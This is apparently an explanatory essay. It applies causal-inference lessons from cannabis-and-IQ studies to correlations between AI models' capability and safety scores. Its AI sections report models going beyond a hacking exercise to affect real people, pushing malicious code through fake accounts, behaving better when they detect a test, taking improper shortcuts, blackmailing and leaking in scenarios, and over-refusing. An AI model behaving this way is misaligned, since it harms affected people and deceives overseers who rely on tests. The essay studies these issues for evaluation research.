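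Being the youngest in the class could also lead to drug use without affecting grades. *Causal Mechanisms of Relative Age Effects on Adolescent Risky Behaviours* (Fumarco, Lafférs and Principe, 2025) analysed surveys of adolescents in 30 European countries and found that pupils a year younger than their oldest classmates were 2.2 percentage points more likely to have smoked marijuana. The researchers traced the effect on substance use partly to how pupils thought they compared academically, which poor grades could influence. But they also traced it to well-being, self-esteem and support from other pupils, and small, immature children may lack friends whatever their grades. In a second survey, relatively young pupils thought drugs less risky and believed that more of their peers used them.

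The evidence on relative age is mixed. Fumarco and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pupils who were young for their grade took fewer risks, although it used a different method. Fumarco and colleagues could separate relative age from season of birth because the cutoff month for school entry differs between countries. In Sweden the youngest pupils are always born in autumn or winter, so any effect of the season on health would look like an effect of grades.

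If being young for the class raised drug abuse by even 0.5% per month through friendships alone, the instrument would overstate the hazard ratio, and the true ratio would be about 1.63 instead of 2.04. An effect of 1.6% per month through friendships would account for the whole result.

*The causal effect of resilience on risk for drug abuse* (2020) gives a concrete reason for this worry. It covers 1,392,800 Swedish men and also uses month of birth as an instrument, but for psychological resilience at 18. If birth month affects drug abuse by changing resilience, some of its effect may not pass through grades. Both analyses could still be valid if poor grades lower resilience and resilience then affects drug abuse, provided that all of birth month's effect passes through resilience. Otherwise, at least one of the estimated effects is partly due to something other than the cause being studied.

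Kendler and colleagues also tested whether birth month affects drug abuse other than through grades. Among people with the same grades, birth month had no association with drug abuse (hazard ratio 1.000 per month, interval 0.997 to 1.004). This doesn't rule out another route, because a December child who gets the same grades as a January child despite being younger probably has more ability or a more supportive home, either of which should make drug abuse less likely. If the true effect of grades is 2.04 and confounding explains the rest of the 2.33, the birth-month ratio should be about 0.997, at the lower edge of the interval. A ratio of 1.000 could mean that there was no confounding, or that some harmful side effect of late birth cancelled this small advantage.

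### Siblings' grades and the family behind them

Results for siblings suggest that birth month is also related to the kind of family a child comes from. In *The causal impact of older siblings’ academic achievement on younger siblings’ risk*, Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues (2026) examined whether an older child's poor grades lead a younger sibling to use drugs. They studied 309,666 pairs of Swedish siblings born no more than five years apart. Between 3 and 4% of the siblings developed a registered drug use disorder.

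For each month later that the older sibling was born, the older sibling's grades were 0.0186 SD lower and the younger sibling's risk was about 0.035 percentage points higher, or 35 extra cases per 100,000 people. The division gives the published estimate:

0.035 ÷ 0.0186 = 1.88 percentage points per SD of the older sibling's grades

The interval is wide, from 0.74 to 3.02. An ordinary comparison gave 2.04 points, and comparing older siblings whose backgrounds predicted the same grades gave 1.26. The instrument estimate is fragile, because its interval would include zero if 15 of the 35 extra cases per 100,000 arose in some other way.

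Some details are consistent with one sibling influencing the other. The estimates were larger for siblings close in age, and largest for pairs of brothers. Adjusting for the older sibling's drug disorder reduced the estimates only modestly, so Kendler and colleagues suspect that siblings pass on a general tendency to break rules.

Kendler and colleagues also reversed the analysis, using the younger sibling's birth month and grades to predict the older sibling's drug disorder. If older siblings' grades affect younger siblings' risk because younger siblings look up to older ones, the reversed estimate should have been much smaller than the original. It was larger, at 2.44 points per SD (1.43 to 3.45). They accept that family-level factors, or siblings influencing each other in both directions, may contribute.

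This result also weakens the 2018 estimate. If the younger siblings' grades fell with birth month as steeply as the older ones' did, and the older siblings also had a 3 to 4% risk, then each month later that a younger child was born would go with 1.1 to 1.5% more drug disorder in the older child. That is nearly as large as the 1.6% increase in people's own drug abuse in the 2018 study. A child's birthday seems unlikely to affect a sibling almost as much as it affects the child, so parents who have children late in the year probably differ from other parents in ways that matter for drug abuse. Adjusting for parents' education hardly changed the sibling estimate, but adjusting for the father's criminal record lowered it from 1.88 to 1.47.

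The hazard ratios of 2.04 and 1.92 are therefore probably too high. The twin estimate of 1.79 does not depend on birth month, so differences between families in when they have children cannot inflate it. Poor grades still seem likely to have some effect on drug abuse, but the size of that effect is much less certain than the published intervals imply.

### Maastricht's ban on foreign customers

The Dutch city of Maastricht accidentally created a test of the opposite path, from cannabis to performance. To reduce drug tourism, its 13 cannabis shops admitted only Dutch, German and Belgian customers from October 2011. The share of customers from other countries fell from 18% to 1.4% within weeks. The city's university had many foreign students, and those of other nationalities also lost legal access, although the ban was not aimed at them.

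Marie and Zölitz, in *‘High’ Achievers?*, compared the grades of business and economics students before and during the ban:

effect of the ban = change in banned students' grades − change in other students' grades

Subtracting the other students' change removes the effect of anything that changed results for everyone, such as easier exams. Marie and Zölitz also compared each student's results with that student's earlier ones, so stable differences in ability cannot explain the outcome. They found that the ban raised grades by 0.109 SD and the share of courses passed by 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 73.9%.

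Grades improved about three and a half times as much in courses that required mathematics or statistics, where earlier research had found that cannabis does the most damage. Students reported understanding their courses better, but not studying longer. When Marie and Zölitz repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a year earlier, or as if it had applied to Belgians, they found no effect.

Only 336 students belonged to the banned nationalities, and only 236 of them had results from both before and during the ban. The published standard error of 0.017 is probably too small. Even if every grade were independent of the others, the number of grades and their spread would imply a standard error of about 0.025. The margin of error would then be about 0.05 either way, and the effect would still be far from zero.

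Marie and Zölitz did not know which students used cannabis, or whether the ban made them stop. In a later survey, 59% of students from the affected nationalities had used it in the past year. If the ban stopped all such users, the effect on each would be 0.109 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.18 SD. If only 38% of them stopped, it would be 0.49 SD, which seems too large for a drug that many of them may have used only occasionally. Part of the improvement could have come from users who cut down without stopping, or from students spending their evenings somewhere other than a cannabis shop. The Dutch usually smoke cannabis with tobacco, so some students may also have smoked less tobacco.

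The ban had no detectable effect on final grade averages or graduation. Those comparisons were less precise, and the ban covered only part of each student's degree, so the study could have missed a small lasting benefit. But a rapid improvement after losing access fits a temporary effect of recent use much better than permanent damage. A temporary effect is also consistent with the finding that the Vietnam-era twins' IQs matched their co-twins' long after they had stopped using cannabis regularly.

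### Genes as instruments

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants as instruments. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so some children happen to receive variants that make them slightly more likely to use cannabis. Those genes are set at conception, before any drug use or IQ test, so neither can have affected them. This rules out reverse causation more firmly than a baseline test does.

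Genetic variants can still be invalid instruments. A variant that makes people impulsive may lead them both to use cannabis and to neglect their schoolwork. Variants are also randomly assigned only among children of the same parents. When researchers compare unrelated people, the variants partly reflect what the parents are like, and parents also shape the home.

Direct evidence of such overlap comes from Ishrat and colleagues, who report that the genetic tendency to try cannabis goes with more education, while the genetic tendency to develop cannabis use disorder goes with less. This matches the cohorts in which high scorers were more likely to have tried the drug but less likely to become dependent on it. A study's answer could therefore depend on which tendency it uses as the instrument.

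In *Testing the association between tobacco and cannabis use and cognitive functioning*, Mahedy, Wootton and colleagues (2021) tested about 3,200 members of the ALSPAC cohort at age 24. In an ordinary comparison, those who had used cannabis regularly from early adolescence had poorer working memory and found it harder to stop an action they had begun, even after adjustment for working memory at about age 11. A genetic analysis, using eight variants associated with ever having used cannabis, found no significant effect of cannabis use on either ability or on recognising emotions in faces.

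The genetic estimate for working memory was −1.41 SD, with an interval from −3.31 to 0.49. On an IQ scale, that would run from a loss of 50 points to a gain of 7. This range includes implausibly large effects and doesn't rule out any serious view of cannabis. Mahedy and colleagues describe their genetic analyses as imprecise and probably underpowered.

However, the eight variants hardly predict who uses cannabis. Statisticians measure an instrument's strength with the F statistic, which compares how well the instrument predicts the supposed cause with how well it would by chance. They usually want a value above 10. The value was between 6.7 and 8.9 in the ALSPAC analyses, compared with 1,337 in the Swedish sibling study.

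A weak instrument can make an estimate biased as well as imprecise. In a small sample, the variants will by chance be more common among people from certain kinds of home, and dividing by a small number magnifies that chance difference. When all the data come from one sample, the estimate is biased towards the ordinary, confounded association. As a rule of thumb, about 1/F of the original bias remains, which is roughly 11 to 15% here. When the data on cannabis and test scores come from different samples, the estimate is biased towards zero, so a null result from such a study may partly reflect this bias.

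The most persistent users in the Dunedin study lost about six IQ points. A study would need a standard error of about 0.14 SD to detect a loss of that size. Mahedy and colleagues' standard error for working memory was 0.97, so a study using the same genetic variants would need nearly 50 times as many people, or about 150,000.

Ishrat and colleagues had larger samples. They used 20 genetic variants linked to cannabis use disorder and eight linked to ever having used cannabis. They also used genetic data on about 33,000 older adults who had taken tests of number memory, reasoning and visual memory. None of the six estimates was significant. For reasoning, the confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.05 SD for each doubling in the prevalence of cannabis use disorder.

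Even this narrow interval allows for a large loss per person, because doubling the prevalence of a rare disorder affects few people. If prevalence rose from 4% to 8%, only four more people in every 100 would have the disorder. If each of them lost six IQ points (0.4 SD), the average would fall by 0.016 SD, well inside the interval. Each would have to lose more than 20 points for the average to fall outside it. The result gives some reason to doubt that cannabis is catastrophic for reasoning, but a loss as large as Dunedin's could easily be present.

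There is even less genetic evidence on whether low ability leads to cannabis use. Ishrat and colleagues had only two usable variants for reasoning ability when they tested for an effect on cannabis use disorder, and found no significant effect. They had no usable variants to test for an effect on ever having used cannabis. Rosoff, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Educational attainment impacts drinking behaviors and risk for alcohol dependence*, had 53 variants for education and data on more than 780,000 people, and concluded that education affects how people drink and their risk of alcohol dependence. But education is not the same as IQ, and a variant that keeps people in school may do so by making them patient or cautious, which could also protect them from addiction.

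## How the same biases can arise when AI models are compared

People who ask whether more capable AI models are more dangerous usually start by correlating a capability score with a risk score. The capability score summarises how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The risk score measures harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Some researchers replace the capability score with a fact about the model's training, such as how much computation its developer used. If the more capable models give more harmful answers, capability may be the reason, but the other explanations for the cannabis correlation all have counterparts here.

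### From base model to assistant

A developer first trains a model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Further training turns it into an assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can test each one as if it were a separate model.

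Further training can greatly change a capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their initial training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024. If the scores are on the same scale, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

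The training a model receives after its initial training can add so little computation that it barely changes the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of o1, o3's predecessor, probably took less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4o's initial training. The total also doesn't show how much of the later training taught the model to code and how much taught it to refuse harmful requests.

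### Two developers

In an invented example, two developers have each released three models.

| Developer | Capability score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12% |
| A | 50 | 10% |
| A | 60 | 8% |
| B | 70 | 22% |
| B | 80 | 20% |
| B | 90 | 18% |

Across all six models, capability and harmful answers are strongly correlated:

370 ÷ √(1,750 × 166) = +0.69

The 370 comes from multiplying each model's difference from the average capability score by its difference from the average harm rate, then adding the results for all six models. The other two numbers are the sums of the squared differences. Among each developer's own models, however, the correlation is −1, because the harm rate falls by 2 percentage points for every extra 10 points of capability. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the developers. B builds more capable models and may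 also do less safety training.

The pooled correlation is still useful for prediction. A customer who knows only that one model scores 45 and another 85 should expect more harmful answers from the second. But the correlation doesn't show that A could make its models safer by making them less capable.

The correlation of −1 may not be causal either. If each developer gave every new model more safety training than the last, the safety training could explain the whole decline. Comparing models from the same developer can also hide a real effect. Suppose B cut its safety training short to be first with a very capable model. The pursuit of capability would then have raised the risk, but holding the developer constant would remove that effect from the estimate, much as adjusting for education may have removed some of the harm from cannabis in the Dunedin study.

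Real samples often contain models from only a few developers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between two safety tests was close to zero across 18 models from eight developers, but leaving out one developer could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

### Release dates and practice for the test

IQ scores adjust for a person's age, but capability scores don't adjust for a model's release date. Newer models therefore tend to score higher, and anything else that changes from year to year will be correlated with capability. Suppose release date correlates at 0.8 with capability and at −0.5 with harmful answers, because developers have become better at teaching models to refuse. The rule for confounders from the cannabis example then gives a correlation of 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 between capability and harmful answers, even if neither affects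 the other.

The release date can also change what a capability score means. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The researchers suspected that the newer models had been trained on similar tasks. This differs from cheating, in which a model is trained on the actual test questions.

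The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, on multiple-choice questions for MMLU and on maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to about half a point on each test, which could easily be chance. As a check, they gave extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. On two other tests, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

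This is good evidence that practice produced most of the newer models' advantage at a given amount of computation. But for questions about risk, adjusting for practice may be wrong. A model that has practised maths is better at maths, and someone who wants to misuse it will not first give older models the same practice. The adjusted score estimates what a model could do after a standard amount of practice, but the harm it can do today depends on the practice it has actually had.

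Developers can prepare models for safety tests as well as capability tests. If they have prepared newer models more thoroughly for both, high capability scores will go with low measured risk, whether or not the models have become safer in ordinary use.

### Models built on the same base

Anyone with modest resources can download a freely available base model and train it further, so a public leaderboard may list hundreds of models derived from the same one. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common cause of all the capabilities of the models derived from it. The study used a leaderboard of 4,576 models, and the researchers could identify the base model of 3,360.

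The base model affected how the scores were related to each other as well as how high they were. Jin and colleagues looked at which test scores tended to rise and fall together among the descendants of each of eight popular base models. The pattern was nearly the same for five of the base models but clearly different for the other three. An analysis that pools all the models can therefore find a relationship that doesn't hold among the descendants of some base models.

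Relatives also make a sample look larger than it is. One base model, Qwen2.5-14B, had 332 descendants on the leaderboard. If the base model accounts for half of the variation in a score, the average of those 332 reveals about as much about models in general as the average of two unrelated models:

332 ÷ (1 + 331 × 0.5) = 2.0

Comparing models fine-tuned from the same base model is much like comparing identical twins. It controls for pretraining data, model size and pretraining compute, even if the developer has kept them secret, but not for later training. Someone who trains a model to stop refusing requests may also train it to write fiction, and the fiction training may lower its maths score. Low capability would then correlate with harmful answers among these models, although neither caused the other.

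Jin and colleagues try to infer which abilities lead to which. For four base models, they found that general reasoning supports the ability to follow instructions, which supports advanced maths. When they added two more base models, the first link became doubtful but the second remained. Their data contain no risk measures, but models can inherit unwanted behaviour as well as knowledge from their base model, so a study of risk has at least as much reason as a study of ability to control for the base model.

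### When the assessed risk changes the model

Developers usually assess a model before they release it, and a worrying result may lead them to add safety training, filter its answers or restrict who can use it. The risk that outsiders measure later is partly a product of this reaction:

risk found before release → stronger safeguards → lower risk measured after release

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. If the two respond differently to a dangerous request, a difference in capability cannot be the reason. A weaker model would have needed such safeguards less, so the most heavily safeguarded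 models can be the ones their developers judged most dangerous.

Another invented example shows how far this can distort a correlation.

| Model | Harmful requests it would fulfil without safeguards | Share of those that safeguards block | Harmful requests it fulfils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 4% |

Capability makes these models more dangerous, but the most capable one has the lowest measured risk. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that capability makes models safer. Another who compared the safeguards with the developer's original assessments might conclude that safeguards make models more dangerous, just as tutoring can appear to lower grades if parents hire tutors mainly for failing children.

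The version that researchers test may also differ from the one most people use. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to general-release models such as Fable 5. The 21% rate is therefore more relevant to what could happen if the safeguards failed, and is not an estimate for Fable 5 in ordinary use.

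Risk could come to determine capability, which would be reverse causation in the strict sense. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to set limits based partly on how well their base models predict text, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If developers kept to this, the most capable models would come from the companies with the best monitoring, and the policy would cause part of any correlation between capability and safety.

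### Which models outsiders can test

Outside researchers can test only the models that developers release or agree to share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies and describes plans to give independent evaluators access. Until such access is common, the choice of which models are released can bias a correlation in the same way as dropout from a cohort study.

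Suppose that developers have trained 400 models, and that capability and risk are unrelated among them.

| Group | Trained | Share released | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, low risk | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| More capable, high risk | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less capable, low risk | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less capable, high risk | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Developers in this example will accept some risk in a model that sells, but have little reason to release one that is both weak and risky. Among the released models, 33% of the more capable ones are high-risk, compared with 11% of the less capable ones, which gives an odds ratio of 4. As with dropout, the bias depends on the last row. If developers had released 20% of the weak and risky models, the odds ratio would have stayed at 1.

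Developers also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examines Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. In the paper's simulations, a developer can gain about 100 points by testing ten variants of a model and publishing only the best. A 100-point lead on Arena corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against the lower-scored model. Some of the best variant's lead is luck, so it would probably score lower if tested again. The paper also reports that Arena had removed 205 models from its rankings without announcement, while only 47 were officially marked as retired.

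Epoch AI notes that models trained with less computation are less likely to be publicly documented or to qualify for its database, so correlations calculated from the database mostly describe large, well-known models.

### Test awareness and unreadable answers

AI models differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested, whereas children taking an IQ test all know it. This awareness can change a model's behaviour. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

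Anthropic's own figure is lower because Anthropic counts only cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the risk measure for the effect of awareness.

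A small experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large. The task offered the model an improper shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added sentence | Took the shortcut, with the sentence |
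|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model did 23 points better without the sentence and 46 points better with it. A safety test as easy to recognise as this one was with the sentence could therefore make the improvement look twice as large as it is. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from a single task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in an earlier experiment. But if more capable models are also better at recognising tests, capability will appear to reduce risk even where it only makes models behave better when observed.

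Test awareness doesn't always make a result misleading. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between awareness caused by the task and awareness caused by the test environment. A very high-stakes request may make a model suspect a test even when the request comes from a real user, in which case the test still represents real use reasonably well. An artificial-looking file system is a bigger problem, because real users don't have one.

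After the hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains the change. Newer models have more of both, so comparing them with older models cannot separate their effects.

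At the other end of the scale, a model may be too weak for a safety test to work. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five sets of tests on 26 small models. The safety tests scored harmful answers 0, safe answers 1, and ambiguous or irrelevant answers 0.5. Ambiguous results were the most common. Under this scoring, a model that produces only gibberish would get 0.5, while one that understands every request, refuses 40% and complies with the rest would get 0.4. The first model would rank as safer, although its score doesn't indicate what it would do if it could understand the requests. Shaik and colleagues found that the rankings changed significantly when they treated ambiguous answers differently.

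### Outside estimates of training computation

Developers often keep their training computation secret, so outsiders estimate it. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest may have used more.

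Errors like this can distort correlations that rely on the estimates. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, compared models' estimated training compute with the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Task length grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.694. If outsiders overestimate a model's compute threefold, the formula predicts tasks 3^0.694, or 2.1, times too long, and the model appears much less capable than it should be for its compute.

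If the estimates of training computation were three times too high for every model, the exponent would not change. But if they were too high for one developer and accurate for another, a study that adjusts for computation would be comparing models with dissimilar training. Researchers could then mistake the estimation error for a difference in how the developers' models behave.

### Where the comparison with children fails

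AI models are built by companies that read the test results, whereas children in a cohort study grow up whether or not anyone tests them. If a study shows that capable models often fail a particular safety test, developers can train the next models to pass it, and the correlation may vanish within months. The Dunedin findings, by contrast, did not alter how cannabis acts on the brain. Capability may therefore have no fixed effect on risk, since the effect depends partly on how developers respond to it.

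It is also unclear what population a sample of AI models represents. The Dunedin children were born in one city over about a year, so researchers could ask how far the results applied to other children. A list of 20 AI models reflects the commercial plans of a few companies, so a confidence interval calculated from it cannot account for models from a new company with different priorities.

Models can be copied, which is the one difference from people that clearly helps researchers. Even identical twins have different experiences before birth, but a developer can make two exact copies of a checkpoint, train only one of them further, and ask both the same questions.

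## Correlations between capability and safety scores across AI models

More capable AI models score higher on some safety tests and lower on others, and on many tests the correlation is close to zero. The result depends on which behaviour a test covers, how it scores answers, and whose models the researchers include. Most samples contain too few independent models to rule out a sizeable correlation in either direction. In all the correlations below, a higher safety score means safer behaviour, so a positive correlation means the more capable models behaved more safely.

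### One score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks do not. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.) Their main analysis covered 26 chat models and had three steps:

- They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled every column to an average of 0 and an SD of 1.
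- They found the weighted sum of the 12 columns that spreads the models out most widely, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Its value for each model is that model's capability score.
- They ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by a safety benchmark, and correlated the two sets of ranks. This rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

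A single score can stand in for 12 benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between two of the capability benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly that level, the first principal component would capture 70% of the variation in the table:

(1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12 = 0.70

The actual share was 71%. Newer capability measures also agree closely. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between Epoch AI's capability index, which combines benchmark results, and Arena's vote-based ratings. So the choice of capability score probably matters much less than the choice of safety test.

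The safety benchmarks gave very different results:

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Calibration error | Being right 70% of the time when 70% confident | +0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
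| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could train a bigger model, see its ETHICS score rise, and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

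Calibration shows how a scoring rule can produce such a correlation. A common measure of it, the Brier score, adds a second term to the calibration error:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and about 0.05, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

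### What such a correlation cannot show

Ren and colleagues take the correlation of +0.82 for ETHICS as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures general ability. But greater capability may also improve a model's moral judgement, or the developers who could afford the most computation may have worked hardest on their models' values. A correlation across finished models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

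Even if capability improves ETHICS scores, a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. Capability correlated negatively with safety scores on two benchmarks that record what models do. One measures sycophancy, and the other, MACHIAVELLI, measures how harmfully models behave in text adventure games. The correlation for MACHIAVELLI was −0.50.

The WMDP result was almost inevitable, because the benchmark tests knowledge of dangerous subjects and gives a higher safety score for fewer correct answers. A model that knows more about everything will therefore do worse. The score reflects what a model could help someone do, which matters if safeguards fail, but not whether it would help.

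As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a near-zero correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. The correlation can also be near zero because opposite effects cancel out. For example, a more capable model may be better at spotting disguised harmful requests, but also better at carrying out the ones it misses.

### Forty-one models from twelve developers

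Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. To measure safety, they had each model make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. They also gave each model 50 forbidden requests, with three published jailbreaks applied to every request.

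They began with 21 models, in which capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. They then tested six more models and found a correlation of +0.54 among those six. Before testing another 13, they wrote down a prediction that the correlation in a still larger sample would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, with a confidence interval that excluded −0.44.

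| Sample | Avoiding blackmail and leaks (95% interval) | Resisting jailbreaks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First 21 models | −0.44 (−0.85 to 0.09) | +0.08 |
| All models | −0.16 (−0.54 to 0.22) | +0.34 (0.03 to 0.60) |

The full sample had 41 models from 12 developers, and 40 of the models had usable results for blackmail and leaks. The estimate of −0.16 was inside the predicted range, but its interval still included −0.44, so only half of the prediction came true. The prediction was also fairly easy, because Wang and colleagues had already tested 27 of the 40 models when they made it. They accept that the pooled result is not independent confirmation and that the whole change from −0.44 to −0.16 could be due to chance.

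In almost the same set of models, higher capability went with slightly more blackmail and leaking but better resistance to jailbreaks. Whether capable models look safer therefore depends on which test is used. Capability also predicted ordinary competence, correlating at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks among 20 of the original models.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that did not exist. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour did more of the harmful tasks they were given, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was close to zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

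### Comparing models from the same developer

Six developers in Wang and colleagues' sample had at least four models each, enough for a rough comparison within each developer.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
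| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are close to the pooled correlations of −0.16 and +0.34, so differences between developers do not seem to have distorted the pooled figures much.

But the average of −0.14 does not describe any of the six developers. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, more capable models behaved better at OpenAI and Anthropic and worse at the other four. The companies may differ in how much safety training they give their best models, or the pattern may be due to chance. Four models can be ranked by safety in 24 orders, one of which matches their order in capability and one of which reverses it. If capability and safety were unrelated, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of three developers with four models each would show a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

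Models with nearly the same capability could behave very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers were associated with about a third of the remaining variation in this score and more than half of the remaining variation in the jailbreak score. Capability was associated with much less of the variation, about 3% for blackmail and leaks and 12% for jailbreaks (the squares of the correlations, −0.16 and +0.34).

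*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle situations involving human rights, also allows comparisons between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

### Safety tests that disagree

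Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because the answer format distorted the scores, leaving 48. They then checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order.

Scores on different capability benchmarks mostly correlated with each other. Tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning, which suggests that both largely measure one general ability. Safety benchmarks often disagreed, even when they had the same stated purpose. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations between pairs varied widely and were often near or below zero. The same patterns appeared when Desai and colleagues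 analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so refusal and over-refusal benchmarks rank models in nearly opposite orders. Making a model more cautious will improve its refusal score and worsen its over-refusal score. If a developer's newest and most capable models are also its most cautious, capability will correlate positively with safety on a refusal benchmark and negatively on an over-refusal benchmark. Both correlations would be correct because the benchmarks measure different behaviors.

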